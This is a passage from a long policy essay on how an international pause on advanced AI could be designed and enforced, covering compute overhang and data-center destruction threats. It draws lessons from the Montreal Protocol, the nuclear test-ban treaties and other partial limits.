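Davidson concludes that the pause becomes less stable, because a government that suspects a rival of cheating may have only days to respond and is tempted to cheat first. Davidson also concludes that if the agreement fails, the race that follows is more dangerous than the one it prevented.

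How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the agreement. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one adds little risk. But if the risk of extinction is 10%, and a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion altogether without the agreement, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

### Threatening to destroy the data centers

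Plan A proposes a remedy for this problem called "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side can destroy the data centers the other has built since the agreement. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless they regularly received a coded message from the rival government. If the agreement collapsed, both sides would fall back on a reserve of chips in the proportions they held before it began.

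Kokotajlo wants the data centers outside both countries because bombing a site near Washington could start a world war. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he would look for other hosts.

Davidson has three doubts about the remedy:

- **Detection could be too slow.** If an explosion takes days, a government may discover it after it is over, or after the cheat has copied its models to a safe place.
- **Destruction could be too slow.** A cheat might disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend the sites. With more than two powers, someone also has to trust a rival to act. If some of Europe's data centers were within reach only of China, the United States could not stop a joint project by China and Europe.
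- **Governments might decide not to do it.** This is the doubt that concerns Davidson most. A country that destroyed a cheat's data centers would have to expect to lose its own.

Kokotajlo responds to the doubt about detection by saying that data centers would publish their research activity in real time, so that rival companies and foreign governments could spot a violation at once. This helps only as long as nobody has tampered with the reporting, which is presumably the first thing a cheater would do.

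The fear of retaliation that stops a country from attacking first in nuclear deterrence could, under Plan A, stop it from punishing a violation. China would have another reason to hesitate, because in the scenario it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, and the reserves would return it to a tenth of the US level. The parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy. Because the cost of stopping rises as investment grows, it would be highest when the parties had to stop.

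Kokotajlo considers the high cost useful because it would keep governments from destroying compute over a tariff dispute but still let them stop something they feared more. He concedes that they might be too timid when the danger was uncertain, for example if an American president believed alignment was solved and other countries weren't sure. He thinks even this would be better than the current race, since everyone would have had several years to examine the evidence.

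Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more credible, but a sensor error would then trigger an attack. Friedman worries about false alarms even when people are in charge. He points out that nuclear deterrence relies on forces that survive a first strike, whereas data centers within a rival's reach would give each side a reason to act before it lost them.

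### Freezing hardware first

Davidson suggests reversing the plan, so that governments would ban new data centers and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the agreement then failed, developers would have better algorithms but no stockpile of new chips, and building more would take time. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar approach that heavily limits the supply of compute, and thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

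The best argument for limiting hardware first is that the choice is easier to reverse. If software progress turned out too dangerous, governments could forbid it and bring more chips online. If they started by adding chips and then found they couldn't verify the agreement, they would have to destroy factories and data centers that millions of people had come to rely on.

However, developers with few chips have a reason to adopt efficient designs that nobody can interpret. Kokotajlo suspects that new kinds of AI carry more of the risk than larger versions of familiar ones, because safety methods that worked before can fail on them. Software also leaks to secret projects far more easily than chips do. In response, Davidson suggests better security and algorithms that work well only on very large clusters or particular hardware. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall but leans toward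 starting with software progress. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that did so.

The case for adding chips is weaker for someone who wants a halt than it is under Plan A. Plan A proposes building superintelligence by about 2040, and spare compute would help developers use safer designs. Under a halt, compute wouldn't be needed for that purpose. The extra chips might make people richer and so keep them in favour of the agreement, but they would also give more companies and governments something to lose from a full stop.

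### Whether overhang matters

Some people think this debate exaggerates the importance of overhang. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* treats overhang as a side effect of delay and argues that nobody should presume it outweighs the delay itself. In the example of the three-year cap, the explosion starts 36 months late and takes about 9 months less, so superintelligence still arrives about 27 months later. That is a good trade if three years of safety research on weaker models is worth more than the nine months lost with the most dangerous ones.

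Another reply is that automated research could make extra chips almost irrelevant. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how AI systems might become much more capable through software improvements alone, on existing hardware. If today's chips are enough for that, a construction freeze doesn't prevent it, and the chips added during a slowdown only worsen an existing danger.

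How far software can go on a fixed stock of chips is uncertain. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula in which research needs both compute and labour, and neither can fully replace the other:

pace = (a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could speed up software progress only about 30 times (with equal weights, a = 0.5, the limit is 2⁵, or 32). Ten years' worth of progress at today's rate would still take only four months, so freezing chips would not be enough to make automated research safe.

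But overhang still matters under the same formula, because the maximum pace is proportional to compute, and 100 times as many chips would raise it 100-fold. Automated researchers also run on chips, so a larger stock can run more of them. Automated research therefore gives governments a reason to limit software as well as hardware, but it doesn't make the growth of hardware harmless.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that an early pause can reduce total risk in a model where risk builds up with the time spent at each level of capability. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total, because the existing AI is still fairly safe. It saves 0.201 later, because compute has grown and the lab passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the risk. In this model, the overhang makes an early pause worthwhile. If speed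 itself caused accidents, for instance by leaving no time to test each new system, the saving would shrink or become a loss.

Overhang is also less of a problem for a short pause by one country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, though that figure depends largely on the assumed catch-up time. If chips doubled in that year, a later explosion would be only about 1.6 times faster by Davidson's calculation. The leader would probably worry more about losing its lead than about overhang.

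### Which inputs to limit

To keep a halt possible, a measure should above all limit growth in the stock of chips. Inspectors can count chips, rebuilding the stock takes time, and a government that blocks a data center won't later have to persuade anyone to destroy it. If new chips are unavoidable, they should go only to registered sites where someone can switch them off.

A slowdown has to limit more than chips, because better algorithms would gradually make existing chips more dangerous. The most practical way to slow progress is probably the rule that reserves most of a company's compute for customers. Kokotajlo guesses that frontier companies spend about half of their compute on research and training, and suggests a limit of 20%. He thinks this might slow progress by 25% to 50%. The rule would require little inspection. But on its own it would let the total stock of chips keep growing,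 and companies could switch the customers' share back to research as soon as the rule lapsed.

Whether to publish research is a harder choice. Plan A requires publication, which helps outsiders notice dangerous work but also gives the results to every secret project. Those results would do more damage to a halt that has to last for decades than to a plan that ends in 2040. Supporters of a long halt therefore have good reason to want the most dangerous methods kept secret, even though the public would then find it harder to judge the risk.

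Of the two American bills, the data center moratorium would limit the most important input, computing power, but only in the United States. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the development of advanced AI, but its published summary mentions nothing that would stop companies from adding chips during the pause.

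## The Montreal Protocol: from partial cuts to a phaseout

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case in which partial limits on a technology grew into an almost complete ban. In 1987 about two dozen governments agreed that by 1998 they would halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By 1992 the parties had agreed that richer countries would stop using them almost entirely by 1996.

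Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so losing it leads to more skin cancer.

People who hope that a partial AI slowdown will lead to a halt often cite the Montreal Protocol. But an earlier partial limit on CFCs did not lead to further limits for most of a decade.

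### The 1978 aerosol ban

In March 1978 three US agencies banned CFCs as the propellant in most spray cans. Consumers barely noticed, because many companies had already switched to other gases or to pumps. An EPA press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978), reported that releases from aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. Aerosols had made up more than half of total US CFC consumption in the mid-1970s, and the ban eliminated nearly half of that total, according to the Federal Register (1993).

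Rabin wrote in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981) that the ban had appeared to satisfy public concern about safety. Meanwhile, the Rand Corporation expected US production for other uses to grow by 7% a year. If the ban left 52.5% of the original consumption and that grew at 7% a year, consumption would return to its old level in nine or ten years (0.525 × 1.07^9.5 ≈ 1).

EPA tried to go further in October 1980, when it proposed freezing production, with deeper cuts once other producing countries made them too. It had decided against deep cuts by the United States alone, partly because the country accounted for only about a third of world emissions. It estimated that a 70% American cut would reduce the eventual loss of ozone only from 32% to 26% if nobody else acted. Rabin adds that such a cut might have lulled foreign producers into ignoring the problem for a while. US industry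 blocked the freeze, and the Reagan administration, which opposed new regulation, took office in 1981.

The ban may not have caused the delay, since the election and a temporary fall in scientists' estimates of the damage would have slowed things down anyway. But the ban removed the use of CFCs that consumers could most easily see and boycott. According to *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021), it also prompted hardly any research on replacing CFCs in refrigerators and foam, because manufacturers could cheaply replace them in spray cans with pumps and other gases.

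The aerosol ban later put the United States at a disadvantage. The Protocol measured cuts from 1986 levels, so other countries could meet the early cuts by restricting aerosols. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory pointed out that the United States had already used that option. A country that limits AI first would face the same disadvantage if a later treaty required equal percentage cuts from a year after its limits took effect.

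The more useful legacy of the 1970s was the power Congress gave EPA in 1977 to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer, without having to prove the harm. The power remained in force but unused, and by 1986 companies again had reason to fear it.

### From Vienna to Kigali

Governments began negotiating a treaty in 1982 but could not agree on limits, so the Vienna Convention they signed in March 1985 restricted no chemicals. It obliged them to cooperate on research and future rules.

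This was a framework convention, which Villalobos and Maas describe in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* as the first half of a two-step process. The convention sets objectives, imposes broad duties and creates bodies such as a regular conference of the parties. Later treaties, called protocols, supply the details. Governments find a framework convention easier to sign because it requires little of them at first.

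Countries agreed on a protocol with binding limits within 30 months of signing the Vienna Convention. Two months after the signing, British scientists helped by publishing their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The 1992 climate convention has the same two-step design, a convention followed by a protocol, but fossil carbon dioxide emissions grew by nearly 75% between 1990 and 2024, so the design by itself can't explain the success on ozone.

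The table shows how the limits tightened. Halons are fire-fighting chemicals. HCFCs and HFCs are replacements for CFCs. HCFCs still damage ozone. HFCs don't, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

| Decision | Chemicals | Limits for richer countries | Limits for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban, 1978 | CFCs in most spray cans | Ban, in the US only | None |
| Vienna, 1985 | None | None | None |
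| Montreal, 1987 | CFCs | Freeze in 1989, 20% cut in 1993, 50% in 1998 | The same steps, ten years later |
| Montreal, 1987 | Halons | Freeze in 1992 | The same, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | CFCs | 50% cut in 1995, 85% in 1997, 100% in 2000 | 100% in 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs | 75% cut in 1994, 100% in 1996 | 100% in 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992, and Vienna, 1995 | HCFCs | Cap in 1996, cuts of 35% in 2004, 65% in 2010, 90% in 2015 and nearly 100% in 2020 | Freeze in 2016, 100% cut in 2040 |
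| Montreal, 2007 | HCFCs | 75% cut in 2010, then as before | Freeze in 2013, nearly 100% cut in 2030 |
| Kigali, 2016 | HFCs | 10% cut in 2019, rising to 85% in 2036 | Freeze in 2024 or 2028, 80% to 85% cut by 2045 or 2047 |

The revisions cut the amount of CFCs a richer country could use by more than half. Between 1990 and 2009, the 1987 schedule would have allowed such a country about 13 times its 1986 use (3.5 years at the full level, 5 at 80% and 11.5 at 50%). The London schedule allowed about 6 times its 1986 use, and the Copenhagen schedule 4.5 times. The original cut would also have failed to solve the problem. Benedick (2005), the former chief US negotiator, recalls in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, later findings that the Antarctic ozone hole would be permanent even if chlorine in the atmosphere stopped increasing.

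### How the treaty could tighten

Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs at least every four years. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) explains that these experts don't represent governments and offer options without recommending a policy. The technology panel sought out people from industry because nobody had yet published much on which substitutes worked.

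The parties can then change the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, which is called an adjustment. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure:

1. The treaty's secretariat sends all parties the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
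3. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the proposal, provided that they include a majority of the poorer countries and a majority of the others.
4. The new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

An adjustment takes effect without ratification by national parliaments, but an amendment, which is needed to add a chemical or create a new institution, binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting adopted both kinds of change on 29 June 1990. The stricter CFC limits took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the text of the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), but the London Amendment did not take effect until August 1992. The Kigali decision on HFCs was also an amendment, and 172 countries, though not all the parties, had ratified it by January 2026.

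Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the protocol. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products that contained CFCs from them. Members also threatened to block non-members' goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as circuit boards, but never did.

Trade rules like these work better the more countries take part. In a hypothetical example, a country that stays out saves 4 units by avoiding the cuts but loses 10 × s, where s is the member countries' share of the relevant trade. It will join once s is above 40%. The Protocol could not take effect until countries with about two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. If their share of trade was similar, then from the day it took effect, a country in this example would have lost about 6.7 units by staying out and saved only 4.

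Poorer countries also got more time and, from 1990, money. China and India, which were expanding refrigerator production, had not joined despite a ten-year grace period. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. The London Amendment created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and both countries then joined. By November 2023 donors had contributed $5 billion. Seven poorer and seven richer countries run the fund, and every decision needs support from both groups.

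A country that misses a target usually reports this itself to a committee of ten parties, which can publicly name it but mostly helps it catch up. UNEP (2026) lists the committee's 77th meeting for October 2026, so the committee is still active many years after CFC production ended.

### Why producers changed sides

DuPont, which made about half of all American CFCs, went from opposing strict limits to leaving the business within a year. People who want AI companies to do something similar need to know why, and the order of events rules out some explanations:

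- In 1979 DuPont reported that alternatives were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much and take ten years to develop. The threat of regulation faded, and the producers stopped their research.
- In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs announced that it would accept international limits.
- In September 1987 governments signed the Protocol.
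- In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over heavily populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced the same month that it would stop making CFCs.

Benedick calls science the indispensable element. But he also says that in 1987 measurements had not shown a meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and that most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. Scientific evidence can explain why governments were worried, but it explains DuPont's exit in 1988 much better than it explains industry's first concession in 1986.

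Another explanation is that substitutes were already available. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues in Dialogue Earth that progress on alternatives came before the treaty and made agreement easier. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, from 1989, also lists acceptable substitutes among the treaty's causes. The law professor Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the negotiations, calls this explanation simply wrong. In a reply published by Grist (2011), he says that companies made the crucial advances because governments had agreed on the 50% cut, and that those advances began only afterward, in early 1988.

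Dugoua tested this by comparing patents and scientific articles on 14 candidate substitutes with those on a group of air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone. After 1987, patents mentioning the substitutes increased by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. A second method gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. The rise in patents was gradual, whereas patents should have jumped as soon as the treaty created a market if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

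This is good evidence against a secret breakthrough. It is weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused the research, because the alarming findings of March 1988 also gave companies a reason to work on CFC substitutes rather than the other chemicals. Parson's account also gives the other side some support, because chemists had known since the 1970s which molecules to try, so companies expected to find substitutes at some price, even though they didn't have them yet.

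Producers also feared that if EPA used its powers, American companies would face limits that European competitors could escape. An international treaty would at least bind everyone. Adil Najam, a scholar quoted in GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, adds that the market leaders expected to switch faster than new competitors in countries such as Mexico, India and China. These motives fit the 1986 concession well, since the concession came before the substitutes and before the strongest evidence of harm.

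It doesn't explain the size of the cut. Parson says that American companies had endorsed something close to a freeze, "screamed bloody murder" at a 50% cut, and kept objecting into early 1988. Benedick remembers them fully endorsing President Reagan's strong position by September 1987. The two accounts can't both be entirely right, and Parson's is easier to reconcile with what DuPont was saying about substitutes at the time.

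The most plausible account combines these explanations. American industry was willing to accept a mild treaty because it feared uneven rules, governments imposed a stricter one, and new evidence then persuaded DuPont to stop making CFCs. The treaty made research on substitutes profitable, which made the complete phaseout affordable. DuPont says it spent $500 million on substitutes in the following years, according to MIT Technology Review. Luck also mattered, because Reagan, who had had skin cancer, overruled officials who wanted to weaken the American position.

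The economist Scott Barrett raises a more basic doubt. His theory, as Dugoua summarises it, is that countries reach environmental agreements only when cooperation is cheap, so a treaty mostly records what they would have done anyway. Dugoua answers that a modest treaty can make further cuts cheaper. In an invented example, ending CFC use is worth 10 units to a country but costs 12, so it refuses. The first half of the cut is worth 5 and costs only 3, so it agrees to that. The second half is also worth 5 and would have cost 9, but research prompted by the first cut lowers the cost to 4, so the country agrees to that too.

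In Levy's trade model, described earlier, this result can't occur because a partial deal never makes the full one cheaper. The 1987 treaty made the rest of the phaseout much cheaper, but the 1978 ban had little effect on its cost.

### Temporary chemicals that lasted for decades

Companies needed HCFCs to abandon CFCs quickly, and HCFCs did far less damage per tonne (about a twentieth as much for HCFC-22, the most common one). But companies that had bought equipment for HCFCs wanted to keep using it, so they soon began defending HCFCs. The schedule agreed in 1992 gave richer countries until 2020 to phase out HCFCs, with a small allowance for repairs until 2030. SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures* shows that poorer countries at one point had until 2040.

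Environmental policy itself had created some of these interests. The fund had paid factories in poorer countries to switch from CFCs to HCFCs. Under a UN climate scheme, some makers of HCFC-22 also earned carbon credits for destroying a by-product, which gave them a reason to keep production high. In 2007 the parties brought the main deadline for poorer countries forward to 2030, still 43 years after the Protocol.

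HFCs then replaced many of the HCFCs and spread for years before governments treated them as a problem. The first proposal to limit HFCs came in 2009, and the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment seven years later. It requires cuts of 80% to 85% rather than a complete phaseout.

Methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows how exemptions can spread. The treaty had allowed exemptions for essential uses without good alternatives. American farmers, including strawberry growers, won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". These exemptions delayed the phaseout by years.

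A treaty limiting AI would probably also allow transitional products, such as models just below the capability limit. Their makers would defend them, creating the same lock-in that can follow any sequence of mild policies. Allowing HCFCs was still worthwhile because regulators knew how much less harm they did than CFCs. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a slightly weaker AI model, and its owner might later use better algorithms to make it stronger.

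### The same machinery for AI

AI already has some counterparts to the ozone panels. An international group of experts published the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI later that year. But no treaty requires governments to revisit a limit when these experts report. Reviews would also have to come much more often than every four years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate used earlier, developers will need only 1/81 as much after four years.

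Adjustments could lower a compute cap without a new round of ratification. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree to such a change. The ozone treaty's rule is stronger because it lets parties tighten limits by vote, although in practice they have done so by consensus. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let a majority of other states decide how much AI it may build. The two countries might accept a rule agreed in advance, such as automatic cuts at fixed dates.

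New training methods would be a bigger problem for a treaty on this model. An adjustment can change the numbers for a listed chemical but can't add an unlisted one. If developers found a way to build dangerous systems that a FLOP limit didn't cover, extending the treaty could require an amendment. The London and Kigali amendments each took more than two years to come into force, and AI may change too much in that time.

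The closest equivalent to the trade rules is control over AI chips, which very few companies can make. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill works somewhat like the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members, although it would put little pressure on China. In the example above, a country that depended on members for only 30% of the relevant trade would save 4 units by staying out and lose 3, for a net gain of 1.

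A fund could pay countries for giving up AI development, or guarantee them access to existing models. If it compensated companies too, it would have to be far larger than the ozone fund, whose $5 billion is about 0.6% of the spending commitments that Anthropic alone disclosed in November 2026. Money is also less likely to persuade China now than it was in 1990.

Grace periods would be dangerous under a global AI halt. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so a few small users could continue for ten years without preventing the ozone layer's recovery. If one project can build superintelligence, a ten-year exemption for even one capable country could defeat the agreement.

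The same difference makes cheating more serious. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of CFC-11. Investigators traced them to illegal production in China, and the Chinese government acted against it. The violation slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery. Scientists had detected the emissions by sampling the air, without entering any factory, but AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

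Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention may be the most practical kind of AI treaty, but only if it contains specific duties from the start on matters where governments already agree. Otherwise, they warn, it could be ineffective, like many earlier framework conventions. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, exempts national defence and work done before a system is deployed, so a protocol limiting training would fit poorly under it. The US-China dialogue could be the start of a better framework if the two governments added, for example, a duty to report large groups of chips and a date for discussing limits.

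### What AI lacks

Substitutes for CFCs let people keep using refrigerators. If frontier AI development were halted, existing models would remain in use, and specialised systems could provide some of the expected medical and scientific benefits, but nothing available would replace everything companies hope to get from superintelligence. The equivalent of a CFC substitute would be a superintelligence that people could reliably control. A ban might encourage research on one, as the Protocol encouraged research on new refrigerants. But chemists can measure in a laboratory whether a substitute destroys ozone, while AI researchers have no comparable test for whether a system will remain under control.

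The ozone treaty also had an agreed unit of harm. Each chemical's tonnage is multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, with CFC-11 set at 1. A hundred tonnes of HCFC-22 count as 5.5 tonnes, and a hundred tonnes of halon-1301 count as 1,000. This let governments limit a whole group of chemicals while companies chose which to cut first. Training compute, counted in FLOP, is similarly easy to add up, but it doesn't measure danger, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

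No government feared that a rival would gain a decisive military advantage by secretly making CFCs. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and could get exemptions to keep doing so, but a country lost little security by giving up the chemicals before its neighbours. Trade rules and payments can outweigh an economic reason to cheat, but they would do much less against the fear of losing a war. The history of arms control is therefore probably a better guide than the Montreal Protocol to whether the United States and China would comply with limits on AI.

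### Whether ozone was an easy problem

In 2024, a commenter on a forum post by Dlal celebrating the treaty called ozone an exceptionally easy problem, because a few companies in a few plants made the chemicals and could easily replace them. Another replied that AI also has only a handful of frontier companies, all in one country, so pausing them for a while wouldn't be that hard.

The reply is partly right. In 1978 five companies made CFCs in bulk in the United States, and one count puts the number worldwide at 15. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated. But Chinese developers are now months behind the leading American ones, so one government could no longer stop the whole field. Concentration also helps governments enforce a decision more than it helps them reach one. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business and it could sell the replacements, while OpenAI and Anthropic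 have little to sell besides AI.

In another piece, *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (Legal Planet, 2026), Parson rejects the idea that the ozone problem was easy to solve. He wrote it for a conference in Colombia where more than 50 governments discussed ending the use of fossil fuels. He argues that companies fight limits as long as they think they can stay in that business. Once enough of them believe the business will end, they put their money and expertise into surviving the change, and none wants to be the last to leave. He applies this to the companies that used CFCs as well as those that made them.

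He recommends starting with a club of the most ambitious countries, because a universal process gives a veto to those who want to block it. The club should limit something visible, set the first limits near current levels, and cut them to zero on dates close enough to force immediate work. Temporary exemptions for essential uses would allow some flexibility without abandoning the schedule.

Parts of the Montreal Protocol's approach suit AI quite well. A compute cap is visible, and a schedule with dates would give investors far more information than a voluntary accord that lets development continue. Companies that expect only more audits have no reason to prepare for a halt. The protocol's club of countries is harder to copy, since an AI club would achieve little without China, which is also the member most likely to want a veto.

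An end date could also backfire for AI. A company that expected a halt in 2030 might try to build superintelligence in 2029, whereas a chemical company could gain only a little by stockpiling CFCs before a ban. The 1987 treaty reduced the incentive to expand early by starting with a freeze and measuring cuts from 1986 levels, before anyone had signed. An AI schedule would need a first limit that applied almost immediately and was strict enough to prevent a race to build superintelligence before the halt.

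## Nuclear tests, virus research and whaling: where partial limits led

Governments turned partial limits on CFCs into a near-total phaseout within five years, but partial limits on other dangerous activities have had varied results. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, nuclear testing moved underground and continued for decades. The US paused funding for certain virus experiments, then replaced the pause with a review procedure. After whaling quotas had failed for more than thirty years, the commission that set them voted to stop commercial whaling.

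### The test ban and what it left out

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested most of their nuclear weapons in the open air. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) recounts that American tests in 1954 caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away, and that radioactive strontium appeared in wheat and milk in 1959. Fallout from that decade's tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, according to a tentative government estimate cited by the National Security Archive.

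Negotiators first wanted to ban all nuclear tests. But seismologists couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides disagreed about inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. In August, two months after Kennedy suspended American tests in the atmosphere, the two governments and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from abroad, but not tests underground.

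This table adds up the three countries' tests from the yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*:

| Period | Atmospheric or underwater | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 457 | 136 | 593 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 1,199 | 1,199 |

The second period is longer, so the totals exaggerate the change. The three countries carried out 537 tests in the ten years to the end of 1963 and 566 in the next ten. Boyer points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 (229) than in the five years before (153), but the earlier five years include a moratorium of almost three years. On these figures, the treaty moved testing underground without slowing it, unless the annual number would otherwise have stayed near its 1962 peak of 177.

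The treaty did limit the size of the explosions, since the largest underground test was about a tenth as powerful as the largest atmospheric one. France and China never signed, and they carried out another 69 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

Testing also continued because Kennedy promised it would, to win support for the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff backed the treaty in the Senate on condition that the government ran a large programme of underground tests, which the treaty allowed, and kept its weapons laboratories strong. Trump's backing for more data centers on the day he signed the AI accord looks rather similar, although nobody has reported that the companies demanded it.

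### Why the protests faded

The campaign against testing collapsed quickly. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965.

Boyer gives five reasons:

- The treaty and calmer relations with Moscow made the risk seem smaller.
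- Underground tests gave newspapers and television nothing to show, so the danger came to feel remote.
- Publicity for nuclear power linked the atom with cheap electricity and medicine.
- Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, whose theory of deterrence held that the weapons existed to prevent their own use.
- The Vietnam War, and the student left that grew up around it, took over the activists' time.

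The treaty contributed directly only to the first two. Vietnam is the most common alternative explanation, but the major American escalation came in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union had folded. The explanation is still possible, because one student group in Wisconsin had switched its focus from nuclear weapons to Vietnam as early as the autumn of 1963.

The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the general easing of Cold War tensions. The Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully in October 1962, and people might have worried less afterwards even if atmospheric testing had continued. The movement was also already struggling. Its largest organization, SANE, had split in 1960 over whether to expel communists. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* says that a decade of campaigning had exhausted many activists, but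 that the treaty also helped convince them and the public that the crisis was over.

This resembles the crowding out in the carbon tax experiments. The test ban removed one part of the problem, the fallout that got into people's milk. An AI law could have a similar effect if it restricted the release of dangerous models while companies kept building more capable ones for internal use. The public would see fewer alarming products, but the development that worries advocates of a halt would continue out of public view.

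Public demand for nuclear limits did eventually return. In June 1982, 19 years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, about a million people rallied in New York for a freeze on nuclear arsenals. A similar delay with AI would be too long for people who expect superintelligence within a decade.

### The long road to a comprehensive ban

The three governments said in the treaty's preamble that they would keep negotiating to end all tests, but they set no date. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. In January 1991 other members held a conference on extending the 1963 treaty to underground tests. The United States and Britain, which could each veto any amendment, opposed the extension.

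More progress came with the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), negotiations on a comprehensive treaty began in January 1994 at a Geneva conference where any member could block agreement, and ended in August 1996 without unanimity. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote in September, 33 years after the partial ban.

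The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). But the treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and nine are missing: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

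Governments have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists no test since 1998 except North Korea's six, the last in 2017. That restraint now looks less secure. In late 2025 Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that a different department does the testing, and that later statements from the administration didn't clarify whether he meant explosions. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also threatened to resume testing, and that Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny.

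Seismometers usually detect underground tests, but a country can muffle one by setting it off in a large cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect. Governments are still working on the verification problem that kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. A compute cap of 10^26 FLOP could likewise let regulators spend years putting off the harder work of finding small sites.

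### Whether the treaty opened the way to later ones

The historian Lawrence Wittner views the same history more favourably. In Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, he treats the 1963 agreement as the first in a series that includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the limits on missiles in the 1970s and 1980s, and the comprehensive test ban. He writes that popular pressure drove both these treaties and unilateral steps, which together cut the world's nuclear weapons from 70,000 to roughly 12,500.

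Some of the links between the partial and comprehensive test bans are real. The Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests, and countries without nuclear weapons used that promise as leverage. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, alongside a commitment to finish the comprehensive ban by 1996. IPPNW says the test ban talks made serious progress only after this agreement.

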